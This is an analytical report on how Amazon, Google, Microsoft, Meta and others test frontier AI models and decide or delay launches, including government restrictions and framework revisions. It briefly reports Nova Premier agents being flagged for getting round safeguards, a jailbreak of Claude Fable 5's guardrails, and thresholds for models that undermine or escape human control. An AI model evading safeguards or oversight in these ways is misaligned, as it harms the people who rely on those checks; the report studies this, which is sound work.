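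The test was also a poor match for the threshold, which depends on how much a model helps a non-expert beyond what public sources offer. Amazon needed an uplift study to measure that. Specialists' scores can show that an answer is accurate, but not whether a novice could have found the same information online or would have known what to do with it. All 120 prompts were about biology, so the human part of the evaluation did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

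Amazon's framework calls for a "maximal capability" evaluation, which finds the most a model can do, followed by a test of the safeguards, but its hacking tests mixed the two. In one of the 40 challenges, Nova Premier planned an attack correctly until a content filter stopped it from writing the final step, and Amazon's staff counted this among the signs of limited practical ability. They suggested that caution from safety training also explained other failures. If so, the results show how the model behaved with its safeguards working, and an attacker who got past them might get considerably more help.

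Amazon's internal security teams also tried to use the model to write malware that evades detection, and had it look for serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They reported that the model deflected these requests or filters intervened when the techniques became advanced. Krishna and colleagues give no success rates for these exercises, and no outside group reviewed them.

The AI research result is the most convincing. Amazon's threshold requires a system to replace human researchers completely, and Nova Premier fell far short of that. In one task, it had to repair a damaged language model and submitted a version that would not load. METR rescored its work on six tasks and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference.

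Nova Premier's behaviour in the simulations was more worrying than its capabilities. Judge models flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier agents for behaviour such as using tools unsafely or getting round safeguards, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro agents. Amazon reviewed the cases and found none that crossed a threshold. METR noticed that filters had been running in its part of the assessment too, and advised Amazon to repeat some tests without them.

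The paper appeared in July 2025, at least two months after Nova Premier's launch, which labindex dates to April. Amazon also published a technical report and model card for Nova Premier, so it may have kept its promise to provide safety information at launch, though in a shorter form. But customers had the model well before they could read that it answered most of the forbidden biology questions.

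### A radiological finding in Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon ran a much larger weapons study for its next major evaluation. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report that nearly 800 people took part in the study, which Nemesys conducted. The study found that the model was below the weapons threshold overall but gave meaningful help with radiological attacks, improving the scientific and technical parts of the plans. Amazon responded by expanding its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics.

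This is the clearest sign that a test changed one of Amazon's models. The framework requires extra safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, so Amazon did more than it had to. The framework was the main reason for the change, because it required the testing and no ordinary customer would have asked for the filters. But Amazon gave up little by making the change, and it is unclear whether the new filters were in place when the model came out in December 2025. If Amazon added them later, the finding improved the product but did not affect its launch.

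Amazon's published account has too little detail for others to check the judgement. It gives no scores for the people with and without the model, and no estimate of the size of the radiological gain. Nemesys found "meaningful" uplift, while the threshold requires "material" uplift, so the result may fall short of the threshold partly because of word choice. The threshold also requires that a non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon, which better plans on paper don't establish.

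The hacking assessment is similarly loose. Amazon's framework sets the threshold at helping a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, to find and exploit valuable new flaws. Krishna and colleagues use this wording in places, but in one passage they describe the threshold as helping a non-expert, which is harder for a model to reach because a non-expert needs more help. The slip probably didn't affect the outcome, since tests on realistic networks found only a marginal benefit, in cloud security. But if testers and managers worked from different versions, they could disagree about whether a stronger model had reached the threshold.

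METR again agreed that the model had not reached the AI research threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon and did not run the tests itself. Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out badly underestimated results and estimate the longest time a model might be in internal use before its public release. The length of internal use matters because Amazon's rules restrict launches but not internal use.

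Amazon said it would publish reports on other models in the family as they became generally available. If Amazon releases a model in preview first, customers could use it before any report appears, as the public did with Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Ergo and the problem of testing for an open release

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which it calls a frontier model, with open weights (Amazon, 2026). Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and that its licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Ergo for an open release.

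A test like the Nova evaluations would not be enough for Ergo. Amazon could rely on filters to stop Nova Premier from finishing an attack, and on monitoring to watch for radiological questions to Nova 2.0 Lite. Neither protection would work on a copy of Ergo on someone else's server. In its framework, Amazon describes such filters as "a first and last line of defense" and sets no separate rules for open weights. It does promise to train models to resist customers' attempts to undo their safety training. For Ergo, that resistance would have to hold against people who have the whole model, unlimited attempts and no fear of losing their accounts.

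Ergo's coding ability is a particular reason to want results on hacking. By Amazon's own figures, Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all seven coding benchmarks, including 74.2% to 69.2% on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 had completed 26% of its attempts at simulated network attacks in Meta's July evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1. Ergo might do worse than GPT-5.5 at those attacks, because writing software is a different skill from breaking into it, but its coding ability makes it unsafe to assume that it would fail them all, as the first Muse Spark did.

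The best argument for releasing Ergo is that it gives attackers little they don't have. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had already published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 47 on an index of general ability where Ergo scores 38, according to Gupta. Amazon's thresholds count only the help a model gives beyond other public tools, so a model that trails a freely available rival will probably stay below them. The argument is reasonable for Ergo, but a test based on it, like Meta's 2025 definitions, would rarely stop a release by a company that trails the leader.

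Ergo's size gives some protection because the model is too large for most personal computers. The smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, and the recommended servers have eight advanced chips and cost $400,000 to $500,000. But a well-funded group could buy or rent such a server and fine-tune the model in private.

Amazon gave commercial reasons for opening the weights. Customers wanted to run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data, and Matt Wood, a senior executive at Amazon's cloud business, said the United States lacked a competitive open model. The framework had no visible effect on the form of the launch. Amazon published a model card with the weights. The most useful results the card could include are Ergo's scores on weapons and hacking tests after Amazon's own staff had tried to remove its safeguards.

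### Microsoft's own models and Suleyman's promise

Microsoft began releasing its own large models later than the others. In August 2025 its Microsoft AI division announced MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained from scratch. The model entered the text rankings in 13th place on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. Microsoft's announcement included no results on weapons, hacking or autonomy.

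Microsoft's framework may not have required deeper tests. A language model well behind the leaders might need only the initial screening with general benchmarks, as might most of the speech and image generators that Microsoft sells under the MAI name. The launch of an MAI model therefore doesn't show whether it had a full assessment or only a brief screening. Outsiders can tell only if Microsoft publishes each model's screening result and the score that would have triggered deeper tests.

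Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, made a more dramatic promise in December 2025, when he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that had "the potential to run away from us". He had recently formed a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people. A new agreement with OpenAI in October had given Microsoft more freedom to pursue such systems on its own.

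Suleyman's promise, like the pause in Microsoft's framework, would stop development as well as release. But he didn't specify what test or level of evidence would trigger it. Almost any capable agent could have some potential to escape control, so a strict reading would stop a lot of research. Under a looser reading, Microsoft could continue until a system had escaped.

Nothing publicly known has tested the promise. MAI-1-preview was too far behind other companies' models to make containment a serious worry, and no MAI launch is known to have raised it. In a real test, Microsoft would have to find that its staff could not reliably contain a model it wanted to keep building, and then decide to stop. Even then, abandoning the model might cost Microsoft relatively little because, unlike most developers, it could keep selling OpenAI's models to its customers.

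### What a record of cleared models can prove

A published finding that a model passed is useful evidence that the company ran certain tests and looked at the results. It also gives outsiders a baseline, so when Amazon tests its next model, they can compare the scores with Nova Premier's and ask why Amazon reached the same conclusion or a different one. Reviewers such as METR and Nemesys stake their reputations on part of the judgement, although they depend on what the company shows them.

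Such a record is almost no evidence of whether the company would refuse a launch. A company that would withhold any dangerous model and one that would release everything would have the same record if all the models they tested happened to be safe, however many they tested. Only a model that failed, or came close enough for the safeguards to matter, would reveal the difference.

Amazon's models have passed partly because they were weaker. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Nova Premier scored 30% and Nova 2.0 Lite 29%, while Muse Spark, which Meta classed as high risk, scored 49.7%. Both Amazon models still beat the expert virologists' average of 22.1%, and the two companies may have run the test differently. But Amazon has conceded that its models lag behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, and a company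 in that position can keep a strict promise for years without giving up much.

The unfavorable radiological finding makes the Nova 2.0 Lite study more credible, since a company that wanted only a clean result would have had no reason to publish it. Amazon could make future passing results more informative by stating before the tests which scores would delay a launch, and by publishing the results of any earlier version that failed and needed changes.

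Amazon's record also leaves out the strongest models it profits from. The company has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and earns money from both that stake and Anthropic's use of its data centres. Amazon's framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", so it does not require the company to run these evaluations on Anthropic's Claude models, whose release decisions depend on Anthropic's own rules.

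## Launches delayed by governments, regulators or weak performance

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, played a part in the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, although Amazon's safety framework does not cover Anthropic's models. On 12 June 2026, Jassy told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the guardrails of Claude Fable 5, according to PBS. The same day, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer.

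No company's framework had called for that. Governments, privacy regulators and disappointing test scores can all delay launches, as public criticism delayed Microsoft's Recall. When a model comes out late or restricted, any of these may be the reason, rather than the company's safety commitments.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The government used export controls, which normally limit the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Its directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

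The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally capable of such work. It also said it had tested the safeguards for weeks before the launch with the US government, the UK's AISI and private groups. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that the government had relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal made anyone safer.

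On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

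OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 partially returned. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the first group had 20 members (Quartz, 2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

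The cause of this delay is unusually clear because Altman wrote on launch day that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, and he called the limited preview "bad news". In its announcement, however, OpenAI wrote that the model had not crossed the critical threshold for hacking in its own framework, but that benchmarks cannot capture every possible use, and that this uncertainty was one reason for stronger safeguards and a "phased release". That passage alone would suggest that OpenAI limited the release out of caution, but by Altman's account the company did not want the restriction.

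In both cases the government was stricter than the company's own rules. The 13 days match Google's later waits with Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which makes it a little more likely that the government's process influenced those waits too.

### What the voluntary framework covers

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to Tech Policy Press.

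The order's 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company used all 30 days and then ran a staged release, the public would wait longer than 30 days.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order includes no equivalent test for biology, so it might not cover a model like the first Muse Spark, which Meta rated high risk for biological weapons but not for hacking.

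Officials went through the finished framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration has not published the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined either condition (*Scoop*, 2026). In September, a source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one (a later *Scoop*, 2026).

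Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that officials want versions as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes their tests more relevant to what the public will use, but any problem they find is then likely to delay the company. During the review, models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees" are to have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though it could also mean government employees handling the copy under review. If Nolan is right, the framework restricts use inside a company, which Google's and Amazon's own frameworks largely do not.

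Open models are reportedly exempt from review. If so, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo would not have needed one, even though nobody can reverse an open release. The exemption would also give a company that wants to launch quickly a small reason to publish a model's weights.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit in September. The list of trusted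 partners and the threshold for a covered model also remain secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company that launches a model in stages is following its own plan or the government's.

### Whether the process is still voluntary

On paper, the arrangement is voluntary. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. A White House official told CNBC in July that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own restriction as voluntary.

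In the same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that future early-access programmes would need explicit government approval for each partner. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their partners themselves. Groups that seldom agree about regulation have concluded that the process amounts to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Cato calls the process "a licensing system in disguise". Another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

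These critics are mostly right about the effect, though the evidence comes from two cases that predate the finished framework. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing a rival lose its best product overnight. It could legally have refused, but an executive could not have been confident that refusing was safe for the company. The legal basis for the action against Anthropic may have been weak. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export control rules are a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. A company might win that argument in court, but the model could easily stop being worth selling before the case ended.

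"Licensing" is an imprecise word for this process, because a licence sets out what its holder must do and gives some protection afterwards. Anthropic says that it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before launch, but it still lost the model. There would be better evidence that the process is voluntary if a company had declined to take part, released a leading closed model and suffered no consequences, but no such case is publicly known. Until there is one, it seems safer to treat the government as a possible cause of any restriction on a leading closed American model since June 2026, even when the company mentions only its own framework.

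### Privacy and competition law in the EU

European regulators have caused longer delays, for reasons that have little to do with weapons or hacking. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU in mid-June. On 13 June the Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, said it had not received a detailed briefing or the company's assessment of the privacy risks, and that Bard would not launch that week. Google launched it on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The regulator therefore accounts for about one of the nearly four months between the two launches. Google had not tried to launch in the EU earlier, perhaps because it expected such questions.

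In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. On 14 June it paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request and said it could not yet launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe, because without local data the product would be second-rate. It began the European launch about nine months later, on 20 March 2025, with a text-only version, although it had not trained the underlying models on EU users' data.

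So Meta eventually launched without the data it had called essential. The regulator had objected to the training, not to the assistant, so Meta might have been able to offer a similar version much earlier. It may have needed the time to settle other legal questions, but holding the product back also put pressure on European officials by showing voters what they were missing because of regulation. A company can blame a regulator for a delay that is partly its own choice, just as it can attribute a delay to its own caution when it also had other reasons.

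Competition law also delayed a launch by Apple, which is not one of the four companies but faced the same European rules. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. American iPhone users got the first features on 28 October 2024 and those in the EU on 31 March 2025. Apple let Mac users in the EU turn the features on in American English from the start, so missing translations can't fully explain the iPhone delay. The EU had applied the act's strictest duties to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's.

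### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Llama 4 Behemoth

Some models are late because they are not good enough. On 19 May 2026, Google wrote that its staff were already using Gemini 3.5 Pro and that it looked forward to releasing the model in June, but it had not done so as of 16 July. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Google was trying to improve the model's coding. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also blamed the number of people involved in preparing a release, and rival groups inside Google that were each building coding tools.

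Bloomberg described the model as months behind schedule. When the report appeared, the model was at least 16 days past Google's public target, and about two months late for those who had expected it at the company's May conference. Measuring from published targets probably understates many delays, because a company announces a date only when it thinks it is close to release.

Meta delayed Behemoth for longer. It previewed the model in April 2025, saying that Behemoth was still in training but already beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta had first aimed to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and had put it off until the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an improvement on earlier models to justify a release.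 Meta is not known to have released it.

The delays below are measured from the planned launch date where it is known, and otherwise from the date of the withdrawal, the pause or the US launch.

| Product | Main cause | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US export controls | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | US government request | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days with selected partners only |
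| Bard in the EU | Privacy regulator | Mid-June to 13 July 2023 | About a month |
| Meta AI in the EU | Privacy regulator, and Meta's response | 14 June 2024 to 20 March 2025 | About nine months |
| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones | Competition law | 28 October 2024 to 31 March 2025 | About five months |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Weak coding performance, internal disputes | End of June to at least 16 July 2026 | At least 16 days |
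| Llama 4 Behemoth | Too little improvement | April 2025 to autumn 2025 at the earliest | At least five months, with no known release |

### Telling weak performance from caution

A company with a disappointing model has good reason to talk about safety instead of performance. Investors and customers may take a poor score as a sign that the company is falling behind, whereas saying that the model is still being tested suggests that it is powerful and that the company is being responsible. When asked about Gemini 3.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson said that the company was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government on model testing". Both statements may well have been true, and the government's process may have taken some of the time. But readers who had not seen Bloomberg's account could easily have concluded that Google was holding the model back for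 safety.

The most useful evidence of why a company delayed a model is a comparison of the model before and after the delay. If its coding or reasoning scores rise while its safeguards stay the same, the company was probably improving the product. It was probably working on safety if jailbreaks succeed less often but the scores don't change. Companies rarely publish both sets of results for both dates, and Google did not do so for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Long delays are harder to interpret because a company will usually improve both capabilities and safeguards over several months.

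Safety test results can help explain a delay if the company dates them. A dangerous result from before the launch slipped would be good evidence of caution. Final results alone would be weaker evidence, since every careful developer runs such tests anyway and may have finished them while engineers worked on something else. If the company publicly released another model with the same dangerous abilities during the delay, danger is unlikely to be the reason it held the first one back.

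Where this evidence is missing, statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight than those that flatter. Altman's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview is more believable than the passage about a phased release, because it made OpenAI look less in control of its own launch. Employees' accounts are useful for the same reason, although engineers may know only why their own part of the work was late. This test can mislead, since a company that found a frightening ability might blame ordinary technical problems to avoid alarming regulators. But companies gain more often from looking careful than from looking incompetent, so an unexplained delay should not count as evidence that a safety commitment worked.

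## Audits across companies and changes to the promises

Researchers have scored many companies against the same criteria, which gives a wider view than examining a single launch. Of the two most detailed studies, one covers what companies do, as far as they disclose it, and the other covers only what they promise in their documents.

### Conduct against the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled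 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each.

These totals hide gaps that matter for launches. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every area of risk named in the commitments. Google was one of the few companies to earn a point for empowering its trust and safety staff, because its pre-launch checks include their assessments. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but their scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.

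A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and only one of the eight promises required publication. The scores can also be too high. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The average for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

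None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed, restricted or withheld a model, so a company could score 100% without ever changing a launch. The cut-off date also excludes every launch since the start of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Muse Spark. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to show whether the commitments changed their actions.

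MIT Technology Review had checked the commitments earlier, on their first anniversary, using replies from six of the first seven signatories. Wang and colleagues report that it found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on public reporting and information sharing.

### What the frameworks promise on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) graded the frameworks of 12 companies without considering anything else the companies had published or done. The team, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

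| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20% | 21% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 22% | 23% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and thresholds | 21% | 27% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 27% | 20% | 28% | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 12% | 15% | 25% | 21% | 20% | 75% |

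Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so a young industry could be expected to score low. The overall figure of 54% in the last column is more informative, because a company could triple the median score just by copying promises others have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long had methods that AI companies could borrow. For internal audits of AI risk, Microsoft scored 50%, Google 10%, and Meta and Amazon zero. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

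The method has a serious weakness, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. It gives a company credit for having a process, even a bad one. A company could set a threshold too high to catch any dangerous model and still score well for defining it clearly. It could also earn credit for promises it never keeps. Meta scored slightly higher than Google under this method, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index, which covers both documents and conduct, also ranks Google higher. METR's comparison of the frameworks covers only documents and gives no scores.

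SaferAI had also helped one of the 12, the Emirati company G42, write its framework, which came third. Google, Meta and Microsoft have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that were scored.

### How the promises changed

Stelling and colleagues found that Google and xAI, which both revised their frameworks during the study, had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. The full record for Google, Microsoft and Meta is more mixed.

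| Version | Change from the previous version | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Google 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Makes a hold on release or development optional | Looser |
| Google 2.0 | Replaces fixed testing intervals with "regularly" | Looser |
| Google 2.0 | Adds AI systems that purposefully undermine human control | Stricter |
| Google 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Drops the sentence about a hold but keeps the approval rule for releases | Unclear |
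| Google 3.0 | Extends the approval rule from general availability to all external releases | Stricter |
| Google 3.0 | Lets rivals' models count in favour of a release | Looser |
| Google 3.0 | Drops a warning that Google's own adoption of the rules may depend on rivals | Stricter |
| Google 3.0 | Replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Looser |
| Google 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Adds lower "tracked" levels and stronger protection for weights | Stricter |
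| Google 3.1 | Exempts some low-risk releases from the full capability assessment | Looser |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Repeats in-depth tests only after a material change, not every six months | Looser |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Reviews the framework at least yearly, not every six months | Looser |
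| Microsoft, February 2026 | Sets a 30-day limit for publishing material revisions | Stricter |
| Meta, 7 April 2026 | Relabels its high tier and lets some critical-risk development continue, but covers more models and requires public reports | Unclear |

The most important change is to Google's promise to stop. In version 1.0 (May 2024), the firmest version, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or instead add protocols such as more precise tests. By version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 omits the sentence.

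Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind no longer needs adequate deployment safeguards to continue developing a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL), though weak security around the model's weights could still be a reason to stop. The change mainly affects development, because Google still promises not to release a model externally until reviewers accept the risk.

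Google also changed which releases need approval. Version 2.0 was in force when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. At that time, Google DeepMind required a review of the safety case for a model at a CCL only before "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental release could fall outside that definition. This gap did not affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not reached any CCL, but it resembles the one UK lawmakers complained about. Version 3.0 closed the gap by covering all external deployments. Version 3.1 then added the exemption for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

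Some changes are hard to classify because Google altered several parts of a threshold at once. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the hacking thresholds if it cut the resources needed for major attacks at least tenfold compared with 2024 AI tools. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the tenfold requirement and changed the baseline to a world without generative AI. The new baseline makes uplift easier to show, but the model must now also add expected harm "at severe scale".

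Google DeepMind also changed its rules on AI systems that could undermine human control. Version 3.0 had two critical levels for this danger, both only illustrative and without a release rule. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind made the first a tracked level with a release rule and dropped the second, which covered models that could escape control even while their reasoning was monitored. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside review, calls the remaining definition "notably vague" but judges the new version an improvement overall. It also notes that Google announced every earlier version in a press release, but not this one.

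Microsoft still promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. But it has not decided how to test for loss of control or harmful manipulation, or how much of either risk to accept, so no test result can currently trigger a pause for those dangers. Microsoft has also ended its six-monthly in-depth tests, which matters because people keep finding ways to make models more capable after release. It still screens models every six months with general benchmarks, which may catch some of those gains.

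Microsoft also changed which models it screens. In 2025 it screened any model that it expected to have frontier capabilities or had trained with more than 10^26 operations. It now screens models covered by frontier AI laws and models it has substantially fine-tuned. The new criteria include some models built by other companies, but Microsoft no longer screens a model solely because it expects the model to have frontier capabilities.

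### Clauses that allow release past a threshold

A company can release a model that seems too dangerous without breaking its safety framework. It may give the model a lower risk rating because similar tools already exist, or it may accept the high rating and decide that the release is justified anyway.

Microsoft's framework bases a model's risk rating partly on how much the model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. A strong open model from a rival can therefore lower the rating from high to medium. Microsoft also weighs benefits, but they cannot offset a high risk rating. Its staff must argue both that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

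Google compares its models with rivals' at a later stage. It measures misuse against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't keep a Google model below a misuse threshold. But once a model reaches one, Google DeepMind may count rivals' weaker safeguards in favour of releasing it. It does not list this factor for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

A separate clause lets Google waive the strong security it recommends for the weights of a model at a CCL if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. This clause alone would not permit the release, because Google must also accept the remaining risk of misuse. But if a rival had already published a similar model, the two clauses together could allow Google to publish a model that had reached a misuse threshold.

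Suppose a company promises not to release any model that raises the yearly chance of a certain attack by more than one percentage point. Without AI the chance is 2%, and the company's new model, with its safeguards, would raise it to 5%, so releasing it would break the promise. Then a rival launches a similar model with weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 5%. The company now calculates that its own launch would raise the chance only to 5.4%. That is within the limit, so it releases the model, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

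The company's reasoning is partly sound, because holding back its model would not remove the rival's. But if five companies in turn each add 0.4 points, they add two points in total, twice what the rule allows any one of them. The calculation also fails if the rival's model becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did for 19 days in June 2026, because the company's model would then account for nearly all of the increase.

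Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry, because when one company lowers its baseline, the others' baselines fall too. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points are right, and they are a reason to limit the total risk from all similar models, though no single company can enforce such a limit.

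### Whether the revisions reflect learning

The companies say their first thresholds were early guesses that they always meant to improve. Google DeepMind described version 1.0 as "exploratory and based on preliminary research" and expected it to "evolve substantially". Microsoft also expected to revise its first version significantly. Keeping a bad threshold just to look consistent would be worse than changing it.

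Some revisions do seem to reflect what companies have learned. Version 1.0 of Google's framework had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Google DeepMind later dropped that threshold and gave its reasons in a footnote, where readers can assess them. It said that its new section on deception covered most of the advanced risk, and that its analysis of misuse suggested no need for heightened deployment safeguards.

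Other changes came with no such explanation. Version 3.0 of Google's framework lists the dates of earlier versions but not what changed. Version 3.1 has a change log, but it does not specifically mention the new exemption for low-risk releases. In its own log, Microsoft attributes the less frequent in-depth tests to "emerging industry standards". Following other companies may be a reasonable business decision, but it does not show that a danger is smaller than expected.

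Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a better explanation. It published extensive reasoning in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This was still a retreat, but outsiders can dispute the reasoning. The strongest evidence that a company changed a threshold because of something it learned would be a case where the old threshold led to the wrong conclusion, with results for the same model under both the old and new rules. Google published no such comparison for Gemini 3 Pro.

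Many of the revisions make the promises stricter, mostly by adding dangers to watch for and security measures. But several of the looser ones relax the rules on when the company must test and when it must stop, which are the rules most likely to affect a launch.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 has made part of this voluntary system law by requiring large developers to publish and implement safety frameworks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them within 30 days of any material change (National Law Review). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

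A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). That is tiny for a company the size of Alphabet, which took in about $1 million every two minutes in 2022. A lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine, because the state would have to show in public that the company broke its own safety rules.

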